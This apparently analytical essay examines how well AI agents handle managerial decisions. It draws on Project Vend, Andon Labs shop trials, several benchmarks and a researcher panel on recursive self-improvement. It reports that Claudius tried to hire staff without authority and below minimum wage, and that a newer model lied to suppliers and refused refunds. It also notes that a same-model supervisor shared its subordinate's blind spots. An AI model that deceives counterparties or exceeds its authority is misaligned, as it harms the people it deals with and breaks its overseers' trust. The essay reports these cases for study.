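Real customers behave in ways that a simulation's designers don't expect. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money in the first phase, partly because staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, improved the instructions and added tools, such as one that always showed what each item had cost. The shop then made a profit in most weeks.

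Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. This is one of the few tests in which a model directs another worker, and the manager wasn't much help. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night, and Seymour approved about eight out of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently.

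Anthropic points out that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, so they had many of the same blind spots. A company that uses one copy of a model to supervise another will have this problem, as it would with raters who share a bias. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks its clearly separate role helped.

Forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. It had to check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. A similar checklist might also help with the late warehouse project, if someone knows what it should include.

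Claudius dealt with people less well. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire, and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. It also agreed to a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, then backed out when someone mentioned that US law bans such contracts.

News reports about other shops are mixed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a busy café in Stockholm where an AI agent had a lease, a budget and full operational authority. Four months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of another Andon Labs shop, which had no customers and was losing money fast. Location and publicity could explain both results, so neither is strong evidence of how well the AI managed.

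Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested the newest models more systematically by having them think up their own businesses and run them with real money. Three models started five businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and that the models could expect no human help.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
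| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little on advertising. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Claude Fable 5.2 sold funeral programmes and building-permit reports, but its advertising cost more than it earned. Many new businesses lose money in their first week, so 77 hours is too short to tell whether that advertising was a waste or an investment. The ranking therefore reflects caution more than managerial ability.

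These tests cover different parts of the job.

| Test | Managerial decisions it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Preparing the documents behind a decision | What happens when somebody acts on them |
| Remote Labor Index | Completing a client's project | Choosing the project |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Prices, stock, suppliers and refunds | Staff, and any goal other than money |
| The 500-day software company | Priorities among customers, products and spending | Staff |
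| Project Vend | Prices, stock, difficult customers and targets for another agent | Day-to-day management of human staff |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | What to sell and how much to spend | Anything that takes longer than 77 hours |

They also test a model that acts on its own, whereas the head of operations wants advice. A manager might ignore good advice, or follow it only when she already agrees. The best test would give a model's advice to randomly chosen managers and compare their companies' results with those of other managers' companies. Bloom and colleagues ran this kind of test with human consultants in the Indian textile plants.

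### Which part of the training deserves the credit?

If a model gives the head of operations excellent advice, it may have learned how from books about late projects, before anyone rated its answers. Training on code may have taught it to keep track of many details, rubrics to compare all the options, and human ratings to ask what matters to her. We can't tell from a high score on any of these tests which kind of training was responsible.

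Some of the models' performance comes from factors other than training. When Chen and colleagues reran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with different software connecting each model to the simulated company, both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and did worse. In Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and staff grew tired of pestering Claudius for discounts, so we can't tell from the improvement in profits which change mattered most.

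To isolate the effect of human ratings, a developer could take one model that has only learned to predict text and train eight versions of it, one for each combination of verifiable rewards, rubrics and human ratings, including none. Each version would then run the same business. Training eight versions of a leading model would cost far more than testing them. According to Andon Labs, a year of Vending-Bench costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so testing each version five times would cost about $4,000 to $32,000 in total.

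Even this experiment might not give a single answer. Suppose the version with no further training makes $1,000, the one with only ratings makes $2,000, the one with only verifiable rewards makes $5,000, and the one with both makes $10,000. Ratings add $1,000 on their own but $5,000 on top of verifiable rewards. Perhaps a model can't make use of what people want until it can keep accurate accounts. Then it would be misleading to say that ratings taught it a tenth of its skill, or half.

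The experiments closest to teaching managerial judgement through human feedback, by Yin and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, did not let the model manage anything. They showed only that human preferences can teach a model to write replies that judges like better.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that separated the effects of training data and model design by combining versions of each from different years between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage where models learn to predict text, than better designs did. Comparing finished models could not have shown this, because developers improve the data and the design together. For the same reason, comparing finished models cannot show how much human ratings contributed.

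Human feedback may account for less of the skill than its place at the end of training suggests. 张 reports that Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gives much of the credit to "mid-training", a stage in which developers train the model on large amounts of artificial examples of reasoning. Millidge thinks this takes a model about 80% of the way to where it ends up after reinforcement learning. The figure is an informed estimate, not an experimental result, and it isn't specifically about managerial decisions.

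Human ratings can also influence a model whose developer never collected any. In the same discussion, John Schulman said many open models learn from Claude's outputs and now write like Claude. If ratings taught Claude to lay out the options before recommending one, those models may have picked up the habit too, and removing ratings from their own training wouldn't remove that influence.

The clearest suggestion about what feedback taught comes from Anthropic, which suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice." This fits the discounts and refunds, and it resembles the sycophancy that OpenAI partly blamed on users' ratings. But Anthropic didn't test the idea by training a less helpful shopkeeper, and models can learn helpfulness from example answers or AI graders as well as from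 human ratings.

The newer models' behaviour in Vending-Bench makes the explanation less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 refused refunds and lied to suppliers, which isn't nice behaviour. Its instructions said that only the final bank balance would count, and its customers weren't colleagues it chatted with every day. So niceness may depend heavily on the situation, and a company might be able to correct some of it with instructions before paying for new training.

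### Deciding what to aim for

People who train models disagree about how long poor judgement will hold the models back. Patel (2026) discussed the obstacles with Schulman, Millidge and Charlie O'Neill in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI.

Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, said that progress keeps stalling wherever models have worse judgement than people or can't check their own work well enough. Each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. A model can write far more code than a person, but that doesn't make the person 100 times as productive. Results from simulated businesses fit this account, since one bad decision about cash can undo months of good analysis.

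All three distinguished between pursuing a goal and choosing one. According to 张, Schulman said that post-training teams need so many people because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. On this view, human feedback matters most for specifying what people want, even if the model learns most of its skill elsewhere.

O'Neill made a similar distinction within AI research, between improving a score that everyone accepts and finding a new goal. His example of the second was Alec Radford's choice to train models to predict text when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. Millidge said that a self-improving AI system would have to set goals, pursue them, judge the results and set new goals for a long time without going off track. He suspects that this independence, which comes naturally to people, may be among the hardest things to reproduce.

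Managers also have to choose goals. The head of operations could ask a model for the fastest way to release her software by 30 June and get a good plan for meeting that date. A better adviser might tell her that the date no longer matters because the warehouses can't switch systems until autumn.

The panel still expected rapid progress. O'Neill said AI could carry out a complex month-long project with colleagues in about a year if the work has convenient software connections, and in two if the AI has to use a browser. Schulman expected a usable version in roughly a year, better at some things than others. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain so many unusual small tasks. They disagreed more about when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. Schulman and Millidge said two years. O'Neill said five to ten, because he thinks the limit is his own ability to take in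 results and decide which experiment to run next, a problem of priorities much like a manager's.

Schulman also gave a reason not to be too pessimistic. Some people at OpenAI in its early days wrongly felt that predicting text wouldn't lead to intelligence, because the important parts would get lost among trivial details. He said that the biggest advances often come from skills carrying over in ways nobody had reason to expect, including from tasks with checkable answers to tasks that are harder to check.

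Patel is more optimistic than O'Neill, and expects superintelligence by 2030. He concedes that models are worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. But he thinks AI research has plenty of checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and that AI could use these to build models that learn better in general. Those models would then become good at other work, much as GPT-6 does almost everything better than GPT-3.

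Cindy Wu objected that turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't game is most of the work. Patel replied that his measures capture general ability, so improvements on them should show up everywhere. His reply is more convincing for the ability to learn than for management. A model that masters a new game in an hour might also learn how a company's warehouses work in a week, if someone gives it the site surveys and lets it question the staff. The company would then need far fewer specialists to rate the model's answers, though its managers would still have to set the priorities.
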